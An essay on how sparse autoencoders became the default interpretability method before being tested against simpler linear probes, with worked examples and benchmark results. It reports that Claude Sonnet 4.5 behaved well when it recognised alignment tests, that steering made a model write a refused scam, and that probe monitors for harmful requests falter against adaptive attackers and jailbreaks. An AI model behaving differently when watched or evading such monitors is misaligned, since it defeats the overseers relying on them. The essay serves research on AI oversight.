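# Enthusiasm, fashion and incentives as drivers of premature consensus in alignment research

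## What it means for an alignment method to look settled before it is tested

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems, including future systems more capable than today's, behave as their developers and users intend. An alignment method is a technique meant to make a system behave as intended or to check whether it does, such as training a model on human ratings of its answers or searching its internal workings for signs of deception. Researchers in a young field have to pick methods before they know which ones work. Sometimes people, papers and money converge on a method before anyone has run the tests that could have shown it to fail, which is called premature consensus. Some of the people who suspect this has happened in alignment research helped to build the consensus they suspect.

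One example comes from interpretability, the branch of research that explains a model's behaviour from its internal workings. In 2024 much of that field worked on sparse autoencoders (SAEs), small networks that rewrite a model's internal numbers as a few active "features" which people can try to label. In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team compared SAEs with the linear probe, an older tool that needs much less compute. They tested how well each detected prompts in which a user asks for help with something harmful, including prompts that used jailbreaks (wordings that get a model to drop its refusals) absent from the training data. Linear probes were nearly perfect. A classifier built on a single SAE feature could not fit the training examples, and one built on about twenty features fitted them well but did distinctly worse on the new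 prompts. The team, which had put a lot of effort into SAEs, cut that work back and speculated that the field had over-invested in them.

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe probes that detect requests for help with cyber-attacks. Their findings informed monitors that now run in public versions of Google's Gemini. Probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones until the team redesigned them, and even the new designs do little against attackers who adapt. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that probes for harmful requests flagged 29% to 42% of the benign but harmful-sounding prompts in an independent set. Both papers measured errors on a task that people outside interpretability care about, while SAE research had grown large with few measurements of that kind.

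### Activations, probes and steering

A language model processes text in small pieces called tokens. At each layer, it represents each token as a list of numbers called an activation. Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but this example uses three. Suppose the prompt "How do I break into my neighbour's email?" produces the activation (3, 1, 2), and "How do I back up my email?" produces (1, 2, 2).

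A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. With the weights (1, −1, 0), the first prompt scores 3 − 1 = 2 and the second scores 1 − 2 = −1, so a rule that flags positive scores catches the break-in and lets the backup through. Training the probe means choosing the weights from labelled examples, so that harmful prompts score high and harmless ones low. For a prompt of $n$ tokens, the standard version averages over all of them:

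$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w^{\top} x_j$$

Here $x_j$ is the activation at token $j$ and $w$ is the list of weights. Probes take little extra compute, only the multiplication and the sum, because the model has to compute its activations anyway.

Steering changes the activations instead of reading them. In the example, subtracting the second activation from the first gives (2, −1, 0). Adding that difference to the backup prompt's activation makes the later layers carry on as though the user had asked about breaking in. In a real model the effect is much less tidy, but it can be strong enough to matter. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a Google DeepMind strategy document from December 2025, describes a case at Anthropic, another frontier model developer. Anthropic's alignment tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had measured a misalignment rate of 0%, which looked like success,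 but the model had become good at recognising tests and behaved well when it recognised one. When Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic subtracted a direction associated with being tested, the measured rate rose to roughly 8%. The direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did not beat it despite the effort the field had spent on them.

### What counts as validation

A method is validated when there is evidence that it does its intended job better than simpler alternatives. A baseline is a simple existing method that the new one must beat. This comparison is easy to skip, but without it a method can look useful when almost anything would have worked. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) describes such a case. Sparse autoencoders at first looked promising because they could find misleading correlations and low-quality data, but simple methods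 then achieved similar results.

To compare methods fairly, researchers need a task that does not presuppose any of them. Smith and colleagues define a downstream task as one that people can describe without mentioning interpretability. Detecting harmful requests is such a task, but finding features that people can label is not, because only a method that produces features can attempt it.

An internal metric, by contrast, is a score defined by the method's own objective. An SAE compresses an activation into a few features and then rebuilds it, and its reconstruction error measures how far the rebuilt version is from the original. Lower error may be progress, but showing that it makes an SAE more useful takes separate evidence. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* includes experiments on artificial data whose true features were known in advance. Three of four leading SAE designs reconstructed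 the data fairly well, accounting for about 71% of its variance, but recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features. Google DeepMind's researchers say they improved reconstruction error for months without knowing what error would be low enough, or what a lower error would let anyone do.

Alignment has the further difficulty that many of its methods are meant for future systems, which nobody can test on yet. Researchers usually substitute a proxy task, a downstream task on today's models chosen to track a goal they can't test directly. For example, suppressing Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested is a proxy for doing the same in a much more capable successor. A bad proxy is as misleading as a bad internal metric. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions of lying, which would score very well on its benchmark but miss strategic deception.

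A failed downstream test does not necessarily show that a method is flawed. Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, made this objection to the harmful-request experiment. He expects that even a perfect SAE, one that split activations into human concepts with nothing missing, might not generalise much better than an ordinary probe. In that case, the experiment tested a different hypothesis from the one people had about SAEs. The DeepMind side replied that people care about detecting harmful intent, and that a wide gap suggests the SAE failed to find the right concepts. It added that several failed applications together had changed its mind. Both positions seem reasonable only if the size of the gap is taken into account, because a near miss would have supported Marks far better than the actual result did.

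### Shared belief and shared behaviour

"Consensus" can mean that most researchers believe a method works, or that most of them act as if it does by working on it, citing it, funding it and teaching it to newcomers. Researchers' actions and beliefs often differ, and a field can devote its effort to a method that few of its members would vouch for. "Premature consensus" here refers to how researchers act.

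An alignment method can look settled before it is tested because people misjudge what their colleagues think. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022) surveyed researchers in natural language processing about their own views and their guesses about everyone else's. Far fewer respondents believed that scale alone would solve most problems in the field than their colleagues guessed. A researcher who makes this mistake may keep quiet about a doubt that many colleagues share. The paper also warns that the answers probably mix belief with signalling, which is a reason to trust the gaps between guessed and reported views more than the percentages themselves.

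Misjudgement can't be the whole story in alignment, though. The survey behind AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* put similar paired questions to about 125 alignment researchers in 2024. They wrongly predicted that their colleagues expected human-level general AI within five years. But they predicted very well which research directions their colleagues found promising, with interpretability and evaluations of models at the top. And most of them thought that current research was not on track to solve alignment and did not cover the range of plausible approaches. These researchers knew what was popular, and largely shared the preference, while doubting that the popular work added up to enough. (AE Studio recruited its respondents through posts on two online forums and has a declared interest in neglected approaches, so the sample may not represent the field.)

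A researcher can reasonably work on a method she gives a one-in-five chance of success, because every alternative looks worse or because a supervisor already has the code. She can also publish a result as a conjecture for others to attack. Each such choice adds to the visible activity around the method, and an outsider who counts papers can't tell how many of the researchers expect it to work. Insiders also have trouble judging what their colleagues believe. In 2026, CaML's *Community polls on alignment controversies II* reported that the people its organisers had talked to held very different intuitions about where the alignment community stood.

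### Enthusiasm, fashion and incentives

Three forces could push behaviour ahead of the evidence, and they need separating because they call for different remedies.

Enthusiasm means overrating a promising result, which even a researcher working alone can do. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post that accompanies the paper by Kantamneni and colleagues, is unusually frank about this. The researchers were "initially tricked by promising results" again and again, and each time the SAEs' advantage disappeared once they looked hard for a strong baseline. They add that they had wanted SAEs to win. Google DeepMind likewise admits that its own researchers share a bias towards "fancy" and intellectually satisfying techniques.

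Fashion means copying others' choices. Someone who copies may reason sensibly that so many capable people must know something, but those people may have been copying too. A hundred adopters would then provide little more information than the first few did. Economists call the extreme form of this an information cascade.

Incentives are rewards, such as jobs, grants, publications and attention, for joining a line of research or announcing results. They can influence a researcher even when the researcher's beliefs are accurate. AE Studio suspects that incentives help explain the popularity of interpretability and evaluations, where progress is more tangible and prestigious than in theoretical work, but its survey did not test this. The rewards for checking other people's claims seem smaller. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, coded ten alignment papers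 and found none that cited an independent replication, outside audit or external adversarial test of its central claim. This was a pilot with a single coder, and with only ten papers, the true share that cite such a check could be as high as about 28%.

If an alignment method failed a test, an enthusiast would be surprised and change her mind. Someone who had adopted the method because others did would change her mind only if she heard about the failure and saw others react. Someone who had joined for the job might have expected the failure, and would stay until the jobs moved elsewhere. Before the test, observers usually see only behaviour, which looks the same in all three cases.

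### Five channels

Enthusiasm, fashion and incentives need some route by which to reach a whole field. Five are plausible in alignment:

- A showcase demonstration is a striking single example, published to show what a method can do, without a systematic comparison. Readers remember the example, and nothing in it tells them how often the method fails or whether something simpler would have done as well.
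- Laboratory announcements carry the reputation and the audience of a company such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI. The same result might get far less attention from an unknown group, so prominence can stand in for strength of evidence.
- In a citation cascade, a claim gains authority because paper after paper repeats it, although nobody has added new evidence. Qualifications tend to drop out on the way, and a hopeful suggestion can end up as background knowledge.
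- Hiring around a method turns a research bet into teams, job descriptions and training programmes. People who have built their skills on the method then have reasons to continue with it that do not depend on whether it works.
- Where downstream benchmarks are missing, no shared test exists on which a popular method could visibly lose. Researchers fall back on internal metrics, which can improve for years whether or not the method is becoming more useful.

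These overlap in practice. A single blog post from a large laboratory can be a demonstration, an announcement and a recruitment notice at once.

### When early convergence is a sensible bet

The main rival explanation is that researchers made no mistake. They must choose what to work on before they have the evidence, and the best available lead may deserve a great deal of effort even when it will probably fail. Suppose a new method has a one-in-ten chance of producing a result worth 100, while the safe alternative is certain to produce one worth 4. The new method's expected value is 10, so a sensible researcher chooses it. If tests later cut the chance to one in fifty, the expected value falls to 2 and she should switch, but her original choice was still correct. Smith and colleagues defend the early investment in SAEs in roughly these terms, arguing that it was most justified while people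 could hope that the method would transform the rest of interpretability.

Early testing can also be a mistake. Lindsey, whose team did the work on Sonnet 4.5, told the DeepMind researchers that he finds objective tasks useful as a final check but not particularly helpful during the research. One project he supervised had no clear goal for a month or two before it yielded something a task could measure, and it might have made no progress if it had started from the task.

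This defence has merit, but it justifies one researcher's gamble more easily than a whole field's. The hundredth person on a method usually adds less than the first, and the alternatives become more valuable to work on as people leave them. The defence is also strongest where no test was available. Some of the relevant tests needed recent models, but the baseline in the harmful-request comparison, a linear probe, did not. Kramár and colleagues trace linear probes back to 2016.

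Distinguishing premature consensus from a reasonable bet requires answering three questions about a method. The first is whether researchers converged on it before it was tested. Dates can settle this, provided the method could have failed the tests. The second is whether something other than merit drove the convergence. This is much harder to establish, because a promising method attracts attention for good reasons as well as bad. The best evidence would be cases where publicity or prestige varied while the quality of the work stayed the same. The third is how quickly the field corrected itself after contrary results appeared. The correction is complete only when people, money and teaching have moved, which may be long after the first negative paper. A fast correction doesn't prove that researchers weighed the evidence well, since they may drop a method because a famous team did, and abandon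 even the uses for which it works.

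## How sparse autoencoders became the default method in interpretability

Interpretability researchers took up sparse autoencoders because a simpler method, reading a network one neuron at a time, had failed. A neuron, which is a unit that outputs a single number, can respond to several unrelated things, as *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes. In the vision model Inception v1, one neuron responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In the small language model that Bricken's team trained at Anthropic, one neuron responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text, so a researcher learns almost nothing from knowing that it is active. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic and would prefer monosemantic units, which respond to one thing each.

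The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by using a different combination of neurons for each concept. The combinations overlap, but they seldom interfere with each other because any one piece of text involves only a few concepts.

Anthropic's team first tried to train models without superposition. Even when they let only one neuron fire at a time, the neurons were still polysemantic, and a small calculation shows why. Suppose four equally common situations, A to D, are each followed by a different word, and the model has one neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron fires only for A, the model gets A right and guesses among three words the rest of the time. Its average loss, the quantity that training reduces, is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the model always guesses between two words,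 and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron. The team gave up on building models without superposition and tried instead to separate the features in the activations of ordinary ones.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE has two parts. The encoder turns an activation $x$ into a longer list $h$, with one entry per feature, and the decoder uses $h$ to build an approximation $x'$ of the original:

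$$h = f(W_E(x - b_D) + b_E), \qquad x' = W_D h + b_D$$

$W_E$ and $W_D$ are tables of weights, and $b_E$ and $b_D$ are constant offsets. The function $f$ is usually ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of $W_D$ is a direction in activation space, and each entry of $h$ gives the amount of that direction in the mix. Nobody tells the SAE which concepts to look for. It learns its weights by minimising

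$$\|x - x'\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i h_i$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second penalizes feature activity, which pushes the SAE to reconstruct each activation from few features. Some later designs replace the penalty with a rule for which entries of $h$ to keep. TopK keeps only the $k$ largest, and JumpReLU zeroes every entry below its own threshold.

A toy model might store three concepts in activations of only two numbers. Bridges have the direction (1, 0), Arabic text (0, 1) and code errors (−0.6, −0.8). A passage about a bridge produces (5, 0), and a passage with a code error produces (−3, −4). The first number changes in both cases, so a researcher can't interpret it on its own. An SAE that has learned the three directions, uses them in both encoder and decoder, and has offsets of zero would score the code-error activation at −3 for bridges, −4 for Arabic and 5 for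 code errors. ReLU sets the negative scores to zero, which leaves $h$ = (0, 0, 5), and the decoder returns exactly (−3, −4).

A passage that contains both a bridge and a code error is harder. The activations add up to (2, −4), and the encoder's scores are 2, −4 and 2. The SAE gives both concepts a strength of 2 when the true strength is 5, and it rebuilds the activation as (0.8, −1.6). Strengths of (5, 0, 5) would rebuild it exactly, but an encoder this simple doesn't find them. Training would adjust the weights to reduce such errors, but SAEs generally work best when few concepts are active together.

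The penalty on activity trains the SAE to underestimate how strongly features are present. With $\lambda$ = 1, giving the bridge feature its true strength of 5 produces a total loss of 5, all from the penalty. Lowering the strength to 4.5 adds 0.25 in error but reduces the penalty to 4.5, for a total of 4.75. The penalty also doesn't determine how many features should represent a concept, because two identical bridge features at 2.5 each incur the same penalty as one at 5. This is one reason to doubt that the features an SAE finds are the concepts the model itself uses.

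The features are unlabeled at first, so a person, or more often another language model, reads the passages on which a feature is most active and proposes a label. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Anthropic's follow-up paper, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) checked the labels of a few chosen features by having Claude 3 Opus rate roughly 1,000 passages for each, from 0 for irrelevant to 3 for a clean match. This tests whether the concept is present when the feature is active. The team found it much harder to measure whether the feature is active whenever the concept is present, and left most of that to future work. That second measurement matters more for catching a deceptive model, because a feature that is active only on real deception may still miss most of it.

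### From word vectors to a research programme

The idea long predates its popularity. Neuroscientists were working on sparse coding in the 1990s. In 2017, Subramanian and colleagues published SPINE, which used a sparse autoencoder to make word vectors (lists of numbers that each represent a word) easier to interpret. In 2021, Yun and colleagues applied a related technique to transformers, the kind of network behind current language models. In September 2023, Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues published *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, which built on earlier work by Lee Sharkey and others.

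*Towards Monosemanticity* came out on 4 October 2023, a few weeks after Cunningham's paper, and acknowledged it as independent work. The Anthropic team recorded 8 billion activations from a tiny language model with one layer and 512 neurons, and used them to train SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features. Most of the analysis concerns one SAE with 4,096 features.

The best-studied feature responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training text but 81% of the tokens that activate the feature and 98% of those that activate it strongly. No single neuron matched it, and the closest responded to a mixture of non-English languages. When the team repeated the process on a second model, trained from a different random starting point, they found a very similar feature (correlation 0.91). These results are good evidence that SAEs can find readable units that a search through neurons would miss.

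Bricken and colleagues compared SAE features with neurons, which was the right baseline for asking whether better units exist. Their paper is weaker evidence that anyone should use SAEs for a practical purpose, such as detecting a particular concept, because it did not set out to compare them with alternatives such as linear probes. They were open about the gaps in their evidence. They had picked the features in their case studies because they were easy to analyse, and had spent "quite some time" looking for a satisfactory measure of SAE quality without finding one. They relied instead on reading features by eye, on how many features were in use and how often, on reconstruction error, and on toy models with known answers. Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* announcement (2023) nevertheless presented the features as a path to breaking complex networks into understandable parts.

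Other researchers quickly took up sparse autoencoders (SAEs). In early 2024 Google DeepMind's interpretability team wrote that its two main goals were to scale SAEs to larger models and to do more basic science on them. The team modelled its update on Anthropic's monthly updates and tried out several of Anthropic's technical suggestions. One of them, a way to revive features that never activate, did worse than the older approach until the DeepMind team modified it. The team adopted only one setting from another batch of suggestions. So DeepMind's researchers shared Anthropic's agenda but checked the details for themselves. They also used SAEs to build steering vectors. Some worked better than the original vectors, but in other cases the team struggled to match the originals.

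By February 2024, four months after *Towards Monosemanticity* was released, Setpal was teaching it to a machine learning club at Purdue University (*Introducing Mechanistic Interpretability*, 2024). By May, Templeton and colleagues described "a flurry of work" that included SAEs for image models and other parts of language models, public SAEs for GPT-2, and several fixes for the problem of understated features.

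Some of this early work was unfavourable to SAEs. Templeton and colleagues cite a 2024 report by Robert Aizi on a model trained to play the board game Othello, where researchers know what the model ought to represent. According to the report's title, SAEs found only 9 of 180 features of the board. They also cite Wes Gurnee's finding that the part of an activation that SAEs fail to reconstruct has odd effects on the model. Anthropic's researchers therefore knew about these problems before SAEs reached the height of their popularity. They treated them as limits to work on, which is a reasonable response to early failures but also the one to expect from a team already committed to the method.

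### Scaling Monosemanticity and Golden Gate Claude

*Scaling Monosemanticity*, published on 21 May 2024, answered the obvious objection to the 2023 results, which was that they came from a toy model with one layer. Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs on activations from the middle of Claude 3 Sonnet, a model Anthropic was selling at the time. The largest had about 34 million features, although 65% of them never activated in a sample of 10 million tokens. Fewer than 300 features were active on a typical token, and together they accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

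Many of the features were striking. One responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in photographs, although the SAE was trained only on text, most of it English. Another responded to bugs in Python, C and Scheme but not to spelling mistakes in ordinary English. When the team set that feature to a high value, the model produced a false error message for correct code. Other features related to deception, secrecy, flattery and biological weapons. Setting the feature for scam emails to ten times its usual maximum made the model write a scam it would normally refuse to write.

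Two days later, according to the *Timeline of Claude*, Anthropic released a public version of Claude with the bridge feature turned up. It stayed online for 24 hours as a research demo (Anthropic, *Golden Gate Claude*). Users found that it mentioned the bridge in answers to almost any question. When the software developer Simon Willison asked it for names for a pet pelican, its first suggestion was "Golden Gate" (Willison, *Golden Gate Claude*, 2024). He called the demo "absurdly fun and weird". In his earlier post on *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), he had described the paper as "big advances".

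The demonstration showed that the model's later layers use the feature's direction, and that the feature's label roughly describes what it does. Anthropic had labelled the feature by looking at text where it was active, then used it to change answers to questions unrelated to bridges. A feature that was only correlated with talk of bridges would not have had that effect.

The public chat demo of Golden Gate Claude could not establish that an SAE is a good way to steer a model. Researchers would need to compare it with simply instructing the model to mention the Golden Gate Bridge in every answer, and with steering along a direction computed from a few contrasting prompts. They would also need to measure how much each approach damages the rest of the answer, and test how many of the millions of other features behave as neatly.

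For a few case studies, *Scaling Monosemanticity* compared SAE features with simple probe directions, which Templeton and colleagues computed by subtraction from the handful of examples they had used to find each feature. They could not interpret any of these directions, and most failed to steer the model as expected, even where the SAE feature succeeded. This evidence favors SAEs only over probes built from a few examples, and the team wrote that they had not rigorously evaluated their features against other steering methods. The result also didn't hold in later work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, where SAEs had no advantage over a single pair of prompts.

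Templeton and colleagues made a different argument for SAEs that doesn't depend on winning such comparisons. Training a probe requires examples of a concept someone has already thought of, whereas a trained SAE provides millions of candidate concepts to search. While studying a prompt on which Claude falsely claimed to have forgotten a word, they found a feature for internal conflict that they might not have predicted. Amplifying it made the model say that it could still recall the word. But they wrote that the work "does not show that any features are *actually* useful for safety".

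### Gemma Scope and the price of joining

In the summer of 2024, Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a large public collection of SAEs for its Gemma 2 models. Its developers reported that they had used over 20% of GPT-3's training compute and saved about 20 pebibytes (more than 22 million gigabytes) of activations.

Christopher Potts, a Stanford linguist who also works on interpretability, has estimated that training the SAEs again would cost between $210,000 and $350,000. A fifth of GPT-3's compute is about 6.3 × 10²² operations, which would take one chip about 175,000 hours at a realistic speed of 10¹⁴ operations per second. He assumed a rental price of $1.20 to $2.00 an hour. The estimate leaves out the cost of running the Gemma models and storing their activations. It may also be too low because Potts thinks the SAEs used a more precise and slower number format than he assumed.

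Because of this expense, few university groups could have trained such a collection, so SAE research on large models depended on what a frontier laboratory chose to release. The release made the method cheap for everyone else, since students looking for a project and sceptics looking for something to test could download the trained SAEs. SAE researchers value the method because it allows open-ended discovery, but according to Potts, it is often cheaper to train thousands or even millions of small supervised models than one large SAE.

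### Potts's account of the convergence

Potts thinks the field's commitment to SAEs was irrational because nobody had studied the alternatives systematically. Looking back in 2026, he wrote that people equated interpretability with SAEs from about 23 May 2024 to 26 March 2025. He often met junior researchers who thought no other approach was conceivable. He considers Golden Gate Claude the moment when the whole field committed itself. An airtight mathematical argument for SAEs might have justified heavy investment before experiments, but he thinks the actual argument was too shaky and the sensible response would have been to spread effort over several methods.

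Potts voiced part of this account during the period it describes. On 5 August 2024, months before the results that changed people's minds, he posted on Twitter that "The rapid convergence around SAEs seems premature to me", and that there was no record of empirical successes to justify setting the other options aside.

Potts was also a competitor. He co-authored AxBench, an evaluation in which simple prompting beat SAEs at steering, and he helped develop a different method for finding meaningful directions in activations. He admits to some sour grapes about the attention that Anthropic's ideas receive. His impression of how the field behaved may still be right, but he formed it while the field was overlooking his own work.

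Potts's dates also need adjusting. Google DeepMind's team had made SAEs its main focus before Golden Gate Claude existed, and the flurry that Templeton and colleagues describe had already happened. For specialists, the decisive event was probably the 2023 paper, or the pair of papers from that autumn. Golden Gate Claude may still have mattered a great deal to students and people in neighbouring fields, the people Potts describes meeting.

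His most serious charge is that researchers gave critical results little weight until influential insiders voiced doubts, and that opinion then swung too far the other way. The swing followed negative results that Google DeepMind's team published in March 2025. It seemed to him that Anthropic also moved away from SAEs that month, in favour of closely related methods such as transcoders, which approximate a step of the model's computation instead of reconstructing a single activation as an SAE does.

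We would expect this if researchers were deferring to status, but there is also a more charitable explanation. A negative result from a team that has spent a year trying to make a method work is stronger evidence than the same result from a rival, because the team has every reason to find settings where the method succeeds and nothing obvious to gain from reporting that it doesn't. A reader who knew nothing about anyone's reputation should still have updated more on DeepMind's results than on an outsider's. How much more is hard to say, and Potts doesn't offer a case in which an insider and an outsider reported equally good evidence and got different receptions.

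### Hendrycks and the charge of hero worship

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, blamed particular people. When DeepMind's team explained in December 2025 why it was giving up on fully reverse-engineering neural networks, he replied that the community should reflect on its "genius worship culture". He named Chris Olah, the corresponding author of *Towards Monosemanticity*, and described him as a close friend of the community's inner circle. He wrote that the approach had dominated for years and that its disappointing outcome was entirely foreseeable.

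Hendrycks can show that he foresaw it, since his doubts led him to leave interpretability out of *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, a 2021 research agenda. But he was criticizing all of mechanistic interpretability, the project of explaining networks in terms of their internal parts, and SAEs are only one stage of it. He also gave no evidence that people chose the work because of Olah. Admiration for a researcher is hard to separate from admiration for the research. Olah's group had produced the theory of superposition that made SAEs seem worth trying, which an admirer could cite as a good reason to follow him.

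### DeepMind's defence of the early bet

The DeepMind team does not regret starting its SAE work, though it has criticised that work more bluntly than most outsiders have. If SAEs had worked as hoped, researchers would have had a readable version of any activation in any model, and many other problems in interpretability would have become much easier. Nobody could rule that out in 2023. The method also passed some tests it might have failed, such as whether it would work on large models.

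The team regrets how it spent the first six months after *Towards Monosemanticity*. It wrote that it learned little in that time about whether the hope was justified, because it was working on internal metrics when it could have been trying the method on tasks. The harmful-request experiment, for example, tested a prediction that the team had made about SAEs and could have checked earlier with little effort.

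They still think SAEs are useful for discovering things nobody was looking for. Researchers have used SAEs to find that models represent whether they know facts about a person or thing, and to help uncover a goal that others had trained into a model and hidden. Their complaint, that the field invested too much, is more modest than Potts's. On this view, the first year of SAE research was a reasonable gamble that people monitored badly, and the mistake grew with every month in which researchers joined without asking for a test.

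### Which channels were at work

The lack of downstream benchmarks is the best documented of the five channels, because the researchers involved described the problem at the time. Bricken and colleagues reported in 2023 that they had no satisfactory measure of success. DeepMind's team complained about the lack of a known right answer in early 2024, and Templeton and colleagues listed "Inability to Evaluate" among their limitations that May. These researchers wanted a better measure, although Olah has also argued that a young field needs freedom from fixed metrics. Meanwhile, results on the available metrics kept improving, which gave researchers something to work on.

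Laboratory announcements clearly influenced what other researchers worked on. DeepMind's team, for example, followed Anthropic's updates closely enough to replicate individual tricks from them. Nobody has shown how much of that influence came from Anthropic's name. Cunningham's group published a similar finding a few weeks before Anthropic did, but a difference in the attention the two papers received would be weak evidence of the name's effect, because Anthropic's paper also contained far more analysis and let readers browse every feature.

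Golden Gate Claude fits the definition of a showcase demonstration almost perfectly. Its effect on researchers is much less certain. The evidence for an effect is Potts's testimony and the timing, but the demonstration came too late to explain why some laboratories had already committed to sparse autoencoders.

There are only hints that hiring played a role. Cunningham, the lead author of the independent 2023 paper, also co-wrote Anthropic's 2024 paper, and the Purdue slides show one group of students learning the method early. Both would also happen if a good idea were spreading normally.

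A citation cascade is possible, but the evidence here doesn't show one. The original papers stated their limitations plainly. To show a cascade, someone would have to find that later authors left out those limitations while repeating the claim that SAEs reveal what a model is thinking.

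## Tests of sparse autoencoders against simpler methods

Golden Gate Claude did not show whether steering a model with a sparse autoencoder works better than simply instructing it to keep mentioning bridges. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora, Potts and colleagues, January 2025) compared the two methods for hundreds of concepts.

### Steering and detecting known concepts

Wu's team took its concepts from Neuronpedia, a website that lists SAE features with labels that a language model wrote. The team sampled 500 concepts for each of two layers in Gemma-2-2B and two in Gemma-2-9B, and used the Gemma Scope SAEs for those layers. If anything, taking concepts from Neuronpedia should have favoured SAEs, because every concept came with a feature that supposedly represented it.

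The other methods needed training examples, so GPT-4o-mini wrote answers that included each concept, and the Gemma models wrote ordinary answers for contrast. The 144 examples for each concept cost less than a cent in total. The simplest method, difference in means, averages the activations for the examples with the concept and subtracts the average for those without it. LoRA uses less compute than full fine-tuning because it trains only a small set of added weights.

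| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA | – | 0.615 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| SAE feature, chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature, chosen using the training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | – |

The detection score (AUROC) is the chance that a method ranks a random text with the concept above a random text without it, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1. For steering, a language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the user's instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, which a single low rating reduces more than it would an ordinary average. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and ratings of 2, 2 and 0 give 0.

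Prompting did best in the steering test, scoring higher than SAEs on 94.5% of concepts, with ties counted as half. Difference in means beat SAEs on only 59% of concepts, and both of those methods scored very low on a scale that goes up to 2. Linear probes steered worse than SAEs. The best method that worked on activations, which Wu's team invented, scored 0.543. AxBench is therefore strong evidence for using prompts, but much weaker evidence that any simple direction will do better than an SAE feature.

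In the detection test, an SAE feature chosen by its label did worse than counting words, in large part because of the labels. When Wu and colleagues ignored the labels and picked whichever feature best separated the training examples, the score rose from 0.695 to 0.917, so the SAE usually contained a useful feature. They acknowledged that automatic labelling tends to pick up particular words and miss abstract ideas, and that this partly explains the SAEs' poor results. But choosing features by how well they separated the training examples didn't help steering at all.

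### Probing when the data are bad

An SAE should be more useful when good training examples are hard to get. Its features are candidate concepts already extracted, so a probe built on them might need fewer examples and be less affected by misleading ones. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this in February 2025 on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline ran on the front page or whether one sentence logically implies another. They used Gemma-2-9B and repeated the main experiments on Llama-3.1-8B.

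Each SAE probe was a linear classifier trained on the 16 or 128 features whose average activity differed most between the "yes" and "no" examples. The baselines were five standard methods that worked directly on the activations.

With 113 tasks and several SAEs to choose from, an SAE probe was bound to win on some tasks by luck. To guard against this, the team simulated a practitioner who tries every method, keeps the one that scores best on validation data, and only then looks at the test data. They ran the simulation with and without SAE probes among the methods. With plenty of balanced data, the SAE probe scored best in validation on 14 of the 113 tasks, but including it slightly lowered the average test score.

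Next they made the tasks harder. They cut the training data to as few as two examples, made one answer as rare as 5%, and flipped up to half of the labels. SAE probes won the validation round on as many as 40 tasks in some of these conditions, and still brought no average improvement on the test data. (For flipped labels, where the validation data are corrupted too, the team compared one SAE probe directly with a standard linear classifier.)

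SAE probes also did worse on eight tasks where the test prompts differed in kind from the training prompts. In one, the probe had to recognise the phrase "living room". A single SAE feature scored 0.99 on English prompts and 0.64 when the team translated them into French. The feature wasn't active on the French phrase, although it was labelled simply as responding to mentions of living rooms. The bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet had worked across several languages, so one feature working well is little evidence that others will.

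How well SAE probes perform depends heavily on the baseline. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic reported a slight advantage for SAE probes that use each feature's highest value anywhere in the prompt. Kantamneni's team had at first looked only at the last token, where SAE probes won 2.2% of the time. When the team let SAE probes search the whole prompt, in a trial on 60 of the datasets, the figure rose to 19.6%. That result would have looked encouraging on its own, but the figure fell to 8.7% once the ordinary probes also had a good way to search the whole prompt.

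The team also compared eight SAE designs released between October 2023 and December 2024. Newer designs did slightly better as probes, but the trend was not statistically significant. This is one of the more worrying results in the paper, because the field had put so much work into new designs.

### Detecting harmful requests

Before running the experiment that Google DeepMind published in March 2025, Smith and colleagues expected linear probes to do better on familiar kinds of prompts and thought SAE probes might do better on unfamiliar ones. An ordinary linear probe weights every number in an activation, so it has more room to pick up accidental patterns in the training data than a probe that can use only a few SAE features.

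The training data combined harmful requests from HarmBench with harmless ones from Alpaca, two public datasets. There were 4,046 training examples and 1,014 validation examples. Another 3,850 examples from different sources tested performance on unfamiliar prompts. These included a set of harmless prompts that sound toxic and that models often refuse by mistake.

The team then altered many of the prompts. They added jailbreaks to some harmful requests and made others harmless by changing what the user wanted done with the text, for example by asking how many words it contained. Four jailbreaks and two of the harmless changes appeared in training. Two more jailbreaks and two more harmless changes (repeat the text in capitals, or list synonyms for its key words) appeared only in the final test. A probe that had learned only to spot dangerous words, or the wording of one jailbreak, would fail.

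Linear probes on one layer of Gemma 2 9B scored 1.0 on the training and validation examples and 0.999 on the unfamiliar ones. A probe using a single SAE feature could not fit even the training examples well. Probes using five or more features closed most of the gap and were nearly perfect on new prompts of the familiar kind, but they lost more accuracy than the linear probes on unfamiliar prompts. The team had predicted that the SAE probes would lose less.

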